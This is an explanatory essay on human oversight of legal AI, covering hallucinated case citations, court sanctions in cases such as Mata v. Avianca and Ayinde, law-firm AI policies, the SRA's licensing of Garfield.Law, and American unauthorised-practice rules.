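# Who should control AI in legal reasoning, and how human oversight of it can be built into institutions

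## What legal AI does and who can oversee it

Legal AI is any AI system that people use to find, interpret or apply law, or to draft text that does so. The term covers research products that law firms subscribe to, software that courts give their judges, and a general chatbot such as ChatGPT when a tenant asks it about a lease. Most current systems run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at American firms for the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. People who represent themselves in court use the same tools, often because they cannot get a lawyer.

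Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, check, correct, override or stop a legal AI system. Several bodies have some claim to oversee it, from the company that sells the tool to the parliament that legislates for it, and their powers differ widely. The jobs people give to AI also differ widely, and a check that suits one may be useless for another.

### Six tasks in one dispute

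Suppose a joiner fits shelves in a café and invoices the owner for £4,000. The owner refuses to pay because the shelves came three weeks late and two of them sag.

The joiner first needs to find the law on how late or defective work affects the right to payment and how long a creditor has to sue. AI does this well. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a 2025 study of legal research, compared answers to 200 American legal questions from four AI products and from lawyers who worked without generative AI. Evaluators gave the products between 74% and 78% and the lawyers 69%, on a scale that gave half its weight to accuracy and most of the rest to the quality of the sources. Vendors took part by choice and could withdraw before publication, which may have inflated the products' scores. Scores fell by 14 points on average when a question involved the law of more than one place.

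A model can also summarise the record, reducing the perhaps 140 messages between the two sides to a one-page chronology in seconds. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarising among the potentially useful tasks for judges, provided they take care that the summary is accurate. This is difficult because, if the summary leaves out the message in which the owner accepted a later date, only someone who reads the original messages will notice. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) therefore focuses on bringing omissions and unsupported claims in summaries of sworn testimony to a human reader's attention.

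A model can then draft the letter demanding payment, the claim, the owner's defence and, for the judge, the judgment. The best models do well on short questions of legal reasoning, and the leader on Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* scored 88.56% in October 2026. They do worse on long pieces of work. *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, from Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, reports that the best model in May 2026 fully passed 7.1% of tasks, though stronger models have come out since. The standard was severe because one missing element failed the whole task, but a single false citation also makes a court filing a failure.

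Advising means telling the joiner whether to sue or take £3,000 and move on. The answer depends on the client's money and patience, which no database records, and on local knowledge. According to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*, 23 models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services, and did better at explaining the law.

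The last two tasks, predicting and deciding, can look alike on a screen. A tool may give the joiner a 70% chance of winning, and that number binds nobody. If the judge sees the same number, it begins to work as a recommendation. If the court's software enters judgment for the joiner unless a clerk objects, the prediction has effectively become a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) treats prediction, recommendation, decision and execution as separate. The separation matters in law because safeguards such as a hearing and an appeal apply to decisions, whether they are made by a judge or by an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose ruling the parties agree to accept.

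### How a model invents a case

A hallucination is output that an AI system invents and presents as fact. The best-known legal example is the case that does not exist.

A public chatbot generates the combination of words that its model predicts to be most likely, which is not necessarily the most accurate, as the Judiciary of England and Wales explains to its judges. It does not take its answers from an authoritative database of judgments. This makes false citations hard to spot, because they can have the correct form. For example, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348 (2d Cir. 1993)" gives a name, a volume in a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year, but *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that the volume and page are those of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A model reproduces the form easily because American judgments are full of such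 citations. But the name of a case can't be worked out from its volume and page numbers, so the model has to learn the pairing from its training data, where an obscure case may appear once or not at all.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as sorting valid statements from invalid ones. They prove that, small corrections aside, a model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate on that sorting test. The sorting is very hard when facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, which are the paper's example, and case citations. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training.

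Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this by giving a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in an exam. On their account, models don't inevitably make up answers, since a model that declined to answer would make no such errors, though it would also be less useful.

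Legal AI has improved unevenly. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight successive default versions of ChatGPT. About 25% of the citations from the early versions were false. That rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of 2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer versions also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) asked six newer and older models which of several holdings (legal rulings) a cited case stood for. When all the holdings were wrong and "none of these" was an option, the models still picked a holding between 38% and 86% of the time. Demir ran them on low reasoning settings, so the strongest systems may well do better.

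Suppliers of legal research tools use retrieval to reduce hallucinations. The software searches a database of real cases and statutes for passages that match the question, then gives them to the model to use in writing its answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, two large legal publishers that had advertised retrieval as a cure. It found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers, a lower rate than GPT-4's without retrieval. (Its definition of hallucination is broader than that of Liu and colleagues, because it includes citing real sources that do not support the statement.) *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight retrieval systems, some of them built on small, older models. Depending on the system, 8% to 48% of answers contained at least one false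 or unsupported claim.

Retrieval falls short because search software mostly matches wording, while a source's legal force depends on things its wording may not show. One LexisNexis tool answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" test from *Casey*, a decision that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The case was real and the passage was on topic, but it was no longer law. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a source supports a claim only if it fits the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the case, and that a dissent or a blog post cannot be used in place of a statute. Such errors are common. A public tracker that Demir cites listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

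Hicks matches each type of error to a check that can catch it. A free online lookup shows whether a case exists. A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a judgment, shows whether the case is still good law. Only a careful reading shows whether the case supports the point, and only a lawyer who knows the client will notice that a fluent draft concedes a good argument.

### Who can control what

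Public bodies can control legal AI only within their jurisdiction, the legal authority to make and enforce rules over a person or a matter. Suppliers and law firms have no such authority over outsiders. They have control because they build the tool or do the legal work.

| Body | Power | Over whom | When it can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Designs, tests, limits and updates the tool; sets terms of use | Its customers | Before release and at each update |
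| Lawyer and firm | Choose the tool, check its output, decline to use it | Their own staff and work | Before anything reaches a client or court |
| Professional regulator | Grants licences, writes conduct rules, disciplines | Licensed lawyers and firms | Before, by licence and rule; after, by discipline |
| Individual court | Demands explanations, rejects filings, orders costs; on appeal, overturns judgments | Parties and lawyers in its cases | Mostly after a filing; before, by standing order |
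| Judiciary's governing body | Approves or bans tools, sets policy, trains | Judges and court staff | Before use; in some systems after, by discipline |
| Legislature | Makes statutes, creates regulators, reserves work to lawyers | Everyone the statute covers, suppliers included | Before, but slowly |
| Market regulator (an authority that polices products and sellers) | Demands evidence, orders changes or withdrawal, fines | Suppliers, and sometimes business users | Before sale if a statute requires it; otherwise after |

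EU law calls whoever develops or markets an AI system the provider, and whoever uses it under their own authority the deployer. In the joiner's case, the software company is the provider and the law firm, or the court, is the deployer. Lawyers and judges also have a non-delegable duty, which stays with them even when someone or something else does the work. The Judiciary of England and Wales tells judges that they are personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name.

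Several bodies in California are addressing the use of AI in legal work. Demir reports that the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, requires those courts to adopt policies on generative AI, while the State Bar, which regulates lawyers, has proposed a duty to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate. A single judge has narrower powers, and a federal trial judge cannot take away a state licence to practise. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a case in which a federal judge barred a California attorney from one Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered the attorney to pay up to $10,000 of the opponents' legal costs.

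If the joiner has no lawyer and asks a free chatbot instead, the professional regulator will usually have no licensed person to discipline, and the court will learn of the matter only if a claim reaches it. Before then, only the supplier, the legislature and a market regulator have much say over what the chatbot tells people.

In many countries a justice ministry pays for the courts' buildings and computers, and it might also choose and supervise their AI. This could threaten judicial independence, the constitutional principle that judges decide free of government pressure, because the government is a regular litigant in tax, immigration, benefits and other cases. A ministry that controlled the tool could change which precedents a search lists first, or how a summary treats a claimant's evidence, without instructing anybody. But if judges alone control their tools, they check themselves,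 often with little technical knowledge. England and Wales combines the two approaches. The judiciary issues its own guidance, but court staff who use AI on a laptop from the Ministry of Justice or its courts agency also need approval from a manager in that agency.

The legal profession has its own conflict of interest. Reserved legal work, which by law only licensed persons or firms may perform, gives lawyers a monopoly. The justification is lawyers' expertise, which is real, as the errors with genuine cases show, but the monopoly also protects their income. A regulator that lawyers run or pay for may be right about a tool's mistakes and still have a motive to exaggerate them, because a tool good enough to advise the joiner for free takes away a client. But not everyone who uses such a tool would otherwise have a lawyer. The Judiciary of England and Wales accepts that chatbots may be the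 only source of advice some litigants get, and adds that these litigants rarely have the skills to verify it.

### What the overseer does, and when

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. For example, a judge reads and signs every judgment that the software drafts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The court's software might issue judgments on undefended invoice claims while a clerk watches and can halt it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can weaken the first arrangement, even though approving every output seems safer. Researchers worried about this bias long before language models existed.

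A signature therefore proves little. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a fault, command of one's own faculties, and the will to do the job properly. A clerk may fall short because the software offers no way to reject a draft, because the file omits the messages about the shelves, because it is the two-hundredth file of the day, or because the court rewards speed. In the paper's workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all, and found it frustrating and ineffective. The workshops were small and did not involve law, but someone had set the time limit and chosen the materials before the checking began.

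Advance control sets requirements that people must meet before they use a tool, such as testing, approval or a licence. It can delay useful products, and the people who write the rules may guess wrongly about the risks. After-the-fact control responds to harm already done, through sanctions, appeals, discipline and damages. It doesn't require anyone to predict the risks, but it depends on somebody noticing the error and having the means to complain, and an appeal could easily cost the café's owner more than the £4,000 at stake. Liu and colleagues call court sanctions reactive and unevenly applied. A fine or an appeal also cannot give the clerk the time and documents that a proper check required. The cases must therefore test the claim that institutions have to design human oversight of legal AI before they use a tool, because they cannot add it afterwards.

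## Sanctions for lawyers who filed invented cases

Judges could punish lawyers for false filings long before anyone used a chatbot for legal research, so sanctions have the longest record of any after-the-fact control. Since 2023, courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases invented by AI, and hundreds of American lawyers have had to explain such citations to a judge.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca moved the case to federal court and asked the judge to dismiss it. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue, and Avianca argued that Mata had missed the deadline. Mata's lawyers replied that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

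Steven Schwartz had handled the claim from the start but could not appear in that federal court, so he kept writing the papers and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed them. Their firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so Schwartz tried ChatGPT, which he took to be a "super search engine". Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) quotes his prompts. Schwartz first told the chatbot to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and got a general answer with no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings and for more cases, and each time ChatGPT invented some.

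On 1 March 2023 LoDuca signed the result under penalty of perjury. He had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them. The judge also searched, with little more success, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. On 25 April LoDuca filed excerpts, which ChatGPT had also written. One of them, *Varghese*, begins as a claim over a man's death, turns into a claim by a passenger who lost his seat to overbooking, and breaks off without a conclusion. Schwartz had searched for the full decision without finding it, but did not tell the court. He did not admit using ChatGPT until 25 May, after the judge had ordered LoDuca to show why he should not face sanctions.

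The lawyers had broken Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure by citing invented opinions as existing law. Under that rule, anyone who signs a court paper, or later argues from it, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe its claims are supported by existing law or by a non-frivolous argument for changing it. If an opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer gets 21 days to withdraw the paper, and unreasonable conduct is enough to justify them. But Judge Castel had raised the matter himself, and in that part of the federal system a judge who does so must find bad faith, which requires more than carelessness. He found bad faith in both men. LoDuca had signed without making any inquiry, and had lied about being on holiday to get more time. Schwartz had every reason to suspect that the cases were invented and had avoided confirming it.

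The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, for which they were jointly liable. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Rule 11 limits a sanction to what will deter these lawyers, or others in their position, from repeating the conduct, and the judge thought the publicity had already provided some of that deterrence. He added that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done in March or April. Mata's claim failed anyway, because he had sued too late.

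### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

In May 2025, a Divisional Court, a High Court bench of at least two judges, heard two English matters. *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) is its judgment on both.

Frederick Ayinde wanted the London Borough of Haringey to house him while it reviewed its decision on his homelessness. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. The reference she gave for one of them belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that a statute requires councils to provide housing during a review, when it only permits them to. Haringey's solicitor asked for copies of the cases, got none, and wrote again. The barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors", and Ayinde's solicitor approved it after changing "I" to "we". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to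 pay £2,000 each. The barrister denied using AI for research, but could never show where the cases came from.

In the other matter, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. His side's papers cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. Many of the others did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the argument. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. This time the judge, whose own name was on one of the fake decisions, discovered the problem.

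The court set out what it can do to a lawyer who files false material, from the mildest response to the most severe.

| Response | When the court would use it |
|---|---|
| Public admonition | Enough on its own only in exceptional circumstances |
| Wasted costs order | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct has caused another party needless expense |
| Striking out the case | The filing abuses the court's process; another judge had just done this to a struck-off solicitor who cited 25 non-existent cases in his own appeal |
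| Referral to the regulator | Likely whenever a lawyer puts false citations before the court |
| Contempt proceedings | The lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true; up to two years in prison |
| Referral to the police | The lawyer deliberately tried to interfere with justice; the maximum sentence is life |

In *Ayinde* the judges thought that the barrister had either deliberately invented the citations or used AI and falsely denied it, and either would be contempt. They chose not to start contempt proceedings because she was very junior, and a case against her alone could not examine the people who had trained her, supervised her and given her work beyond her competence. They referred her to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, and asked it to look at her supervision as well. Al-Haroun's solicitor had not realised that the cases were false,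 so the judges ruled out contempt but referred him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. They also referred Ayinde's solicitor to that regulator for his weak response to the council's letters.

Professional bodies had been publishing warnings about ChatGPT since October 2023, and the judges concluded that guidance alone was not enough. They called on heads of chambers, who lead the offices that barristers share, and on the managing partners of law firms to take "practical and effective measures" so that every lawyer understands and complies with the duty to check. They warned that at future hearings of this kind, the court will ask whether those leaders have done so. The judgment does not specify the measures, but it extends the threat beyond the lawyer who signed the document to the leaders who could have had it checked first.

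### From the signature to the regulator

American and English procedures are much the same. Both start with the signature, which identifies a person who must answer for the document, whoever wrote it. That person cannot delegate the duty to verify it, and courts have interpreted this strictly. LoDuca could not rely on a colleague of more than 25 years, and Al-Haroun's solicitor could not rely on his client. In a Canadian case described in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026), a contractor had drafted the document, but the Alberta Court of Appeal held the lawyer responsible for its invented citations, even though he had banned AI tools at his firm. Buying a specialist product does not transfer the duty either. According to Vaquill, a company that sells American legal data, counsel in *Farris*, a 2026 federal appeal, had used Westlaw's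 CoCounsel, and the court remarked that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers.

Someone then has to notice the false citation, as the opponent did in *Mata* and *Ayinde*. Opponents in an adversarial system have good reason to check, since a false citation damages the other side's credibility and may bring an award of costs. Relying on them works less well when they have no lawyer or have been equally careless. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that a judge removed lawyers after learning that both had used AI in their arguments. In such a case only the judge and court staff can catch the error, and false citations have appeared in judges' own rulings too.

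The size of the sanction depends heavily on how candid the lawyer is afterwards. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), Vaquill reports, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient had she been more forthcoming. Another appeals court, in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months, also noting that an early admission might have helped. This gives lawyers a reason to admit the error early, which helps because the court needs to know quickly which authorities it can trust. But it also means that much of the punishment is for the cover-up, and a lawyer who checks nothing and apologises promptly may receive only a light sanction.

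The last sanction is referral to a regulator, which can be the most serious because a regulator or disciplinary tribunal can take away the right to practise. In Colorado, a disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. The lawyer had learned that the cases were fake before a hearing, said nothing to the court, and falsely blamed an intern.

### Rules inside the firm

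In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA), the US legal profession's national body, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI, which includes advice on what lawyers should do before they sign a filing. The opinion is not binding, but it applies the ABA's model conduct rules to generative AI, and most states base their own rules on that model.

On competence, it asks lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, though they needn't be experts. How much they must verify "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", as quoted by Vaquill (GAI is generative AI). On confidentiality, a tool that learns from its users' input may reveal one client's information in an answer to somebody else. A lawyer therefore needs the client's informed consent before entering their information into such a tool, and a standard clause in the engagement letter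 is not enough. On supervision, managers must set clear policies on permitted uses and make sure that staff are trained. On fees, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time spent. If instructing the tool takes 15 minutes, the client pays for that time and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. A lawyer can therefore bill for checking under an hourly arrangement, but under a fixed fee the time spent checking reduces the firm's profit.

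Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the oldest and most prestigious American law firms, had most of the supervision measures the opinion asks for. Its lawyers had to complete training before using AI tools, which told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Its office manual required them to check every AI-generated citation independently before filing. On 9 April 2026, the firm filed an emergency motion in the New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, part of a Cambodian conglomerate. The motion misquoted real authorities and cited some that do not exist. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner noticed the errors. According to *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, the firm's three-page list of corrections covered about three dozen errors, though some were clerical slips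 unrelated to AI.

Andrew Dietderich, the partner who wrote to the judge to apologise, said that the lawyers had not followed the AI policy and that the firm's ordinary citation checks had also missed the errors. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype*, also notes that a secondary review failed. *Human-in-the-Loop Won’t Save You*, a blog post by the legal AI seller Luminance, claims that senior partners reviewed what is apparently the same filing, but the accounts of the letter confirm only that a second review took place and failed.

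This casts doubt on whether firms can solve the problem with policies. The firm had written its rules in advance and had the money to enforce them, but nothing in the accounts of the letter suggests that those rules could block the motion from being filed. A lawyer in a hurry could skip the check and still file. The managing partners whom the English judges addressed could formally comply by adopting a similar manual.

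### What the count of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known public list of these cases. It had 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, close to the 2,203 matters that Demir reports for the same month. The United States accounts for 1,492 of them, or 68%, and the rest come from dozens of other countries. Among the American entries, Vaquill counted 885 that involve people representing themselves and 587 that involve lawyers. About 20 involve neither, for example because an expert witness supplied the false material.

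The list has grown quickly. MPR News (2025) reported 206 cases in July 2025. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) gives 808 for the United States alone in March 2026, so the American total rose by about 85% in the next seven months. Only 18 of the entries involving American lawyers date from 2023 and 2024 together, compared with 207 from 2025 and 361 from the first nine months or so of 2026.

The threat of sanctions does not deter every lawyer. When the *Mata* story broke, the software developer Simon Willison hoped that it would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, a hope he now recalls with some embarrassment (Willison, 2025). The National Law Review describes a lawyer who kept filing unchecked AI output after the judge, Katherine Failla, had issued orders and threatened sanctions.

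The number of filings found to contain invented cases can rise even if sanctions are deterring lawyers. Suppose that lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and courts find invented cases in 100 of them, and that the next year they file 50,000 and courts find invented cases in 250. The count more than doubles, but the rate halves from 1% to 0.5%. Nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted or how many false citations escape notice. The proportion that escapes notice has probably changed, because opponents and judges now look for false citations. Even a falling rate would not prove that lawyers had become more careful, because the tools have changed too. Liu and colleagues found that the share of invented citations in ChatGPT's drafts fell sharply between its early and later versions.

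Charlotin says that *AI Hallucination Cases* includes, with a few exceptions, only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out other fake citations. Not every entry led to a punishment. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill counts 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a payment of more than a dollar, either as a penalty or to cover the other side's fees. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000.

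Comparing lawyers, who can lose their licence, with people who represent themselves does not isolate the effect of professional discipline. People who represent themselves have more entries, but they may also use AI more and have fewer means of checking it. In most of the American cases, there is no professional for a regulator to discipline, and the court can only warn the person, order them to pay costs or reject their argument.

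Larger fines may also not help much, because a penalty deters people who know they are taking a risk. Schwartz testified that it had not occurred to him that ChatGPT could invent a case. Few lawyers can plausibly say that today, and AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and wrote that ignorance was "no longer an excuse". Most lawyers who still get caught were probably rushed or assumed that somebody else had checked. Fear of a fine might lead a firm to change its procedures, but it is less likely to make a tired associate more careful.

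### Whether the signer should take the blame

The main criticism of this system is that it punishes the last person in a process that others designed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in a 2019 paper that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure over which they had little control and so protecting the technology and its makers. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, much of the blame fell on operators who had received poor information from their machines.

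Legal AI fits this description in some ways. Suppliers decide whether a tool shows its sources or indicates uncertainty, and even paid research tools hallucinate, but the supplier pays none of the fine. Often the supplier is not mentioned. The tool is named in only 117 of Vaquill's 587 entries, and in between 30 and 40 of those it is a product made for lawyers. Some lawyers may not realise that they are using generative AI, since search engines put AI summaries above their results and Social Science Space found the proofreading program Grammarly among the tools used in such cases. Luminance complains that with most products "The tool does the easy part. The lawyer carries the risk." Luminance has a product to sell and recommends buying a better system, but its complaint about incentives is fair.

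The usual reply is that the person who signs a filing can check it most cheaply and reliably. This draws on an idea made famous by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The facts of the leading cases support the reply. The pilots of flight 447 had a few minutes and confusing instruments, whereas Ayinde's barrister could have searched the National Archives' free website or walked to her Inn of Court's library. The High Court of Justice treated any lack of paid subscriptions as marginal mitigation at best. Schwartz knew of free lookup sites and had learned that *Varghese* could not be found. If the signer does not check, the expense falls on others and grows. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who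 uncovered his use of AI.

Courts do not always sanction everyone involved. The English judges cleared the paralegal who had emailed the "cosmetic errors" letter on her supervisor's instructions. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken the conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway.

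On balance, the reply succeeds for the lawyers in *Mata*, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, who ignored obvious warnings or did no checking. It is weaker as a general rule, because the people who can check most easily may not do so reliably. Sullivan & Cromwell's reviewers could easily have looked up each case, but they missed the errors. Software could do that lookup for every draft, and Charlotin has built a checker that attempts it. A supplier could run such a check before showing a draft to the user, or a court's filing system could run one before accepting it. The lawyer would still have to judge whether the real cases support the argument.

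Judges in these cases can do little to divide the work in that way. The supplier is not a party, so the lawyer would bear the sanction even if the supplier could have prevented the error more easily. Judges can, however, demand the check earlier. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes a new state court rule under which filings must include verification that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The court in *Lnu* required the sanctioned firm to make certifications for two years, while the court in *Fletcher* said it had considered a certification rule for its whole circuit and decided against one. Certification requires the check before filing, but the same lawyer still has to sign for it.

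## Licensing an AI law firm in England and policing unlicensed legal advice in the United States

A professional regulator can examine a legal AI system before any client relies on it, whereas a court usually sees only the finished filing. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, examined Garfield.Law's system before authorising the firm in 2025. American authorities have mostly acted after a product was on sale, using consumer law and rules against the unauthorised practice of law, which bar unlicensed people from doing lawyers' work.

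### How Garfield.Law got its licence

Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, chose debt claims because his brother-in-law, a plumber, had customers who didn't pay and found it too expensive to chase them. Young then recruited a physicist, Daniel Long, to provide the technical expertise.

The joiner with the unpaid £4,000 invoice could use the service. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, a client uploads the invoice and any contract, and the software checks whether there is a claim, whether the time limit for suing has passed and, using company records, whether the debtor is solvent. The client can then send a polite reminder for £2 or a letter before action for £7.50, which is the formal demand that precedes a claim. The letter identifies Garfield as an AI service. If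 the café's owner replies that the shelves sag, the software asks the joiner for the relevant facts and drafts a response. It can then issue the claim, apply for judgment if the owner does not respond, and prepare the documents and written argument for a trial. The firm takes the small fixed costs that the court rules allow for this later work.

The SRA spent eight months on the application and, before granting it, sought reassurance that the firm had processes to check the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. It also looked at hallucinations and confirmed that the system "will not be able to propose relevant case law", which the SRA considers a high-risk area for language models.

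This restriction is stronger than the office manual at Sullivan & Cromwell, because a hurried user cannot skip it. It hardly limits Garfield, since a small debt claim usually depends on what the parties agreed and whether the work was done properly, and the judge seldom needs a precedent to decide that. It would severely limit a tool for writing appeals. It also doesn't prevent other errors, such as misreading the date on an invoice, which could lead the software to wrongly tell the joiner that it is too late to sue.

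The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* shows that the firm's licence permits much more than the product needs. The licence took effect on 14 March 2025 and covers litigation, advocacy in court, probate and other reserved work. The register lists only general conditions, not the bar on case law or the £10,000 ceiling. Those limits seem to depend on how the firm built its system and on the SRA's continuing supervision. This will matter when the product changes, and Young has already named small housing disrepair claims as a possible next area.

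### Who checks, and who answers for errors

Garfield takes no step until the client approves it, which puts a human in the loop, but the client can check only part of the work. The joiner knows when the shelves arrived and can correct a wrong date, but came to Garfield because they could not judge whether a letter states the law correctly.

The legal checking therefore falls to the firm, which had a team of about 15 at its launch, including four solicitors and a barrister. Young began by watching every document that the system generated in live claims. Once confident in the results, he planned to check a sample chosen according to risk. Some such change is almost unavoidable at the firm's prices, because a solicitor who charges £200 an hour would use up the whole £7.50 fee for a letter in two minutes and 15 seconds. Under sampling, the lawyers are on the loop for most documents, and the protection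 they provide depends on how well the sample is chosen.

The SRA holds named solicitors accountable for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and the register lists Young as both head of legal practice and head of finance and administration. Garfield must also carry the minimum insurance that the SRA requires of every law firm it regulates. A client who loses a good claim through the software's error therefore has a responsible solicitor, backed by an insurer, while someone who got the same bad advice from a free chatbot would probably have neither. Elish's worry that human operators take the blame for a machine's mistakes also applies less here, because Young helped to design the system and can change it.

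Garfield won its first trial in 2026. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees after a three-hour hearing at Wandsworth County Court, where the judge also dismissed a counterclaim. The software had helped prepare the court documents and witness statements, but a human barrister argued the case, as Solicitor News' *SRA-regulated AI law firm wins first court case* notes. One win is little evidence of how often the system errs. Figures on errors, complaints and abandoned claims would be better evidence, but neither the firm's publicity nor the SRA's announcement includes them.

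Garfield's early customers included law firms as well as plumbers. Young said that 60% of those firms were using it to recover their own unpaid bills, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*.

In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, which started with immigration law. Instead of generative AI, it uses software that follows decision paths people have written from the law, so anyone can trace how the software reached an answer (Legal Futures, *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*). In *Future of law*, an article for the International Bar Association, Thomas (2026) says no other country currently mirrors the SRA's approach.

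Two firms in about a year is a small number, and licensing in England also has a large gap. English law reserves only a short list of tasks to licensed persons and firms. The list includes conducting litigation, so Garfield needed a licence, but it doesn't include giving general legal advice. A chatbot that only tells the joiner what the law is therefore doesn't need a licence from the SRA.

### How American unauthorised-practice rules work

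Most American states reserve far more legal work for licensed lawyers than England does. In Illinois, courts count preparing legal documents and, in general, advising clients on any legal matter as practising law, whether or not a case reaches court. People may represent themselves, but they need a licence to represent anyone else.

These rules have two origins. For decades after the American Revolution, many states let almost anyone practise law, and Indiana's constitution of 1851 extended the right to every voter. Illinois was stricter, and in *Robb v. Smith* (1841) its Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent. The court said the licensing law protected against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) describes a second motive that appeared later in the century, when corporations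 began doing legal work without lawyers and became powerful competitors. In 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services to customers.

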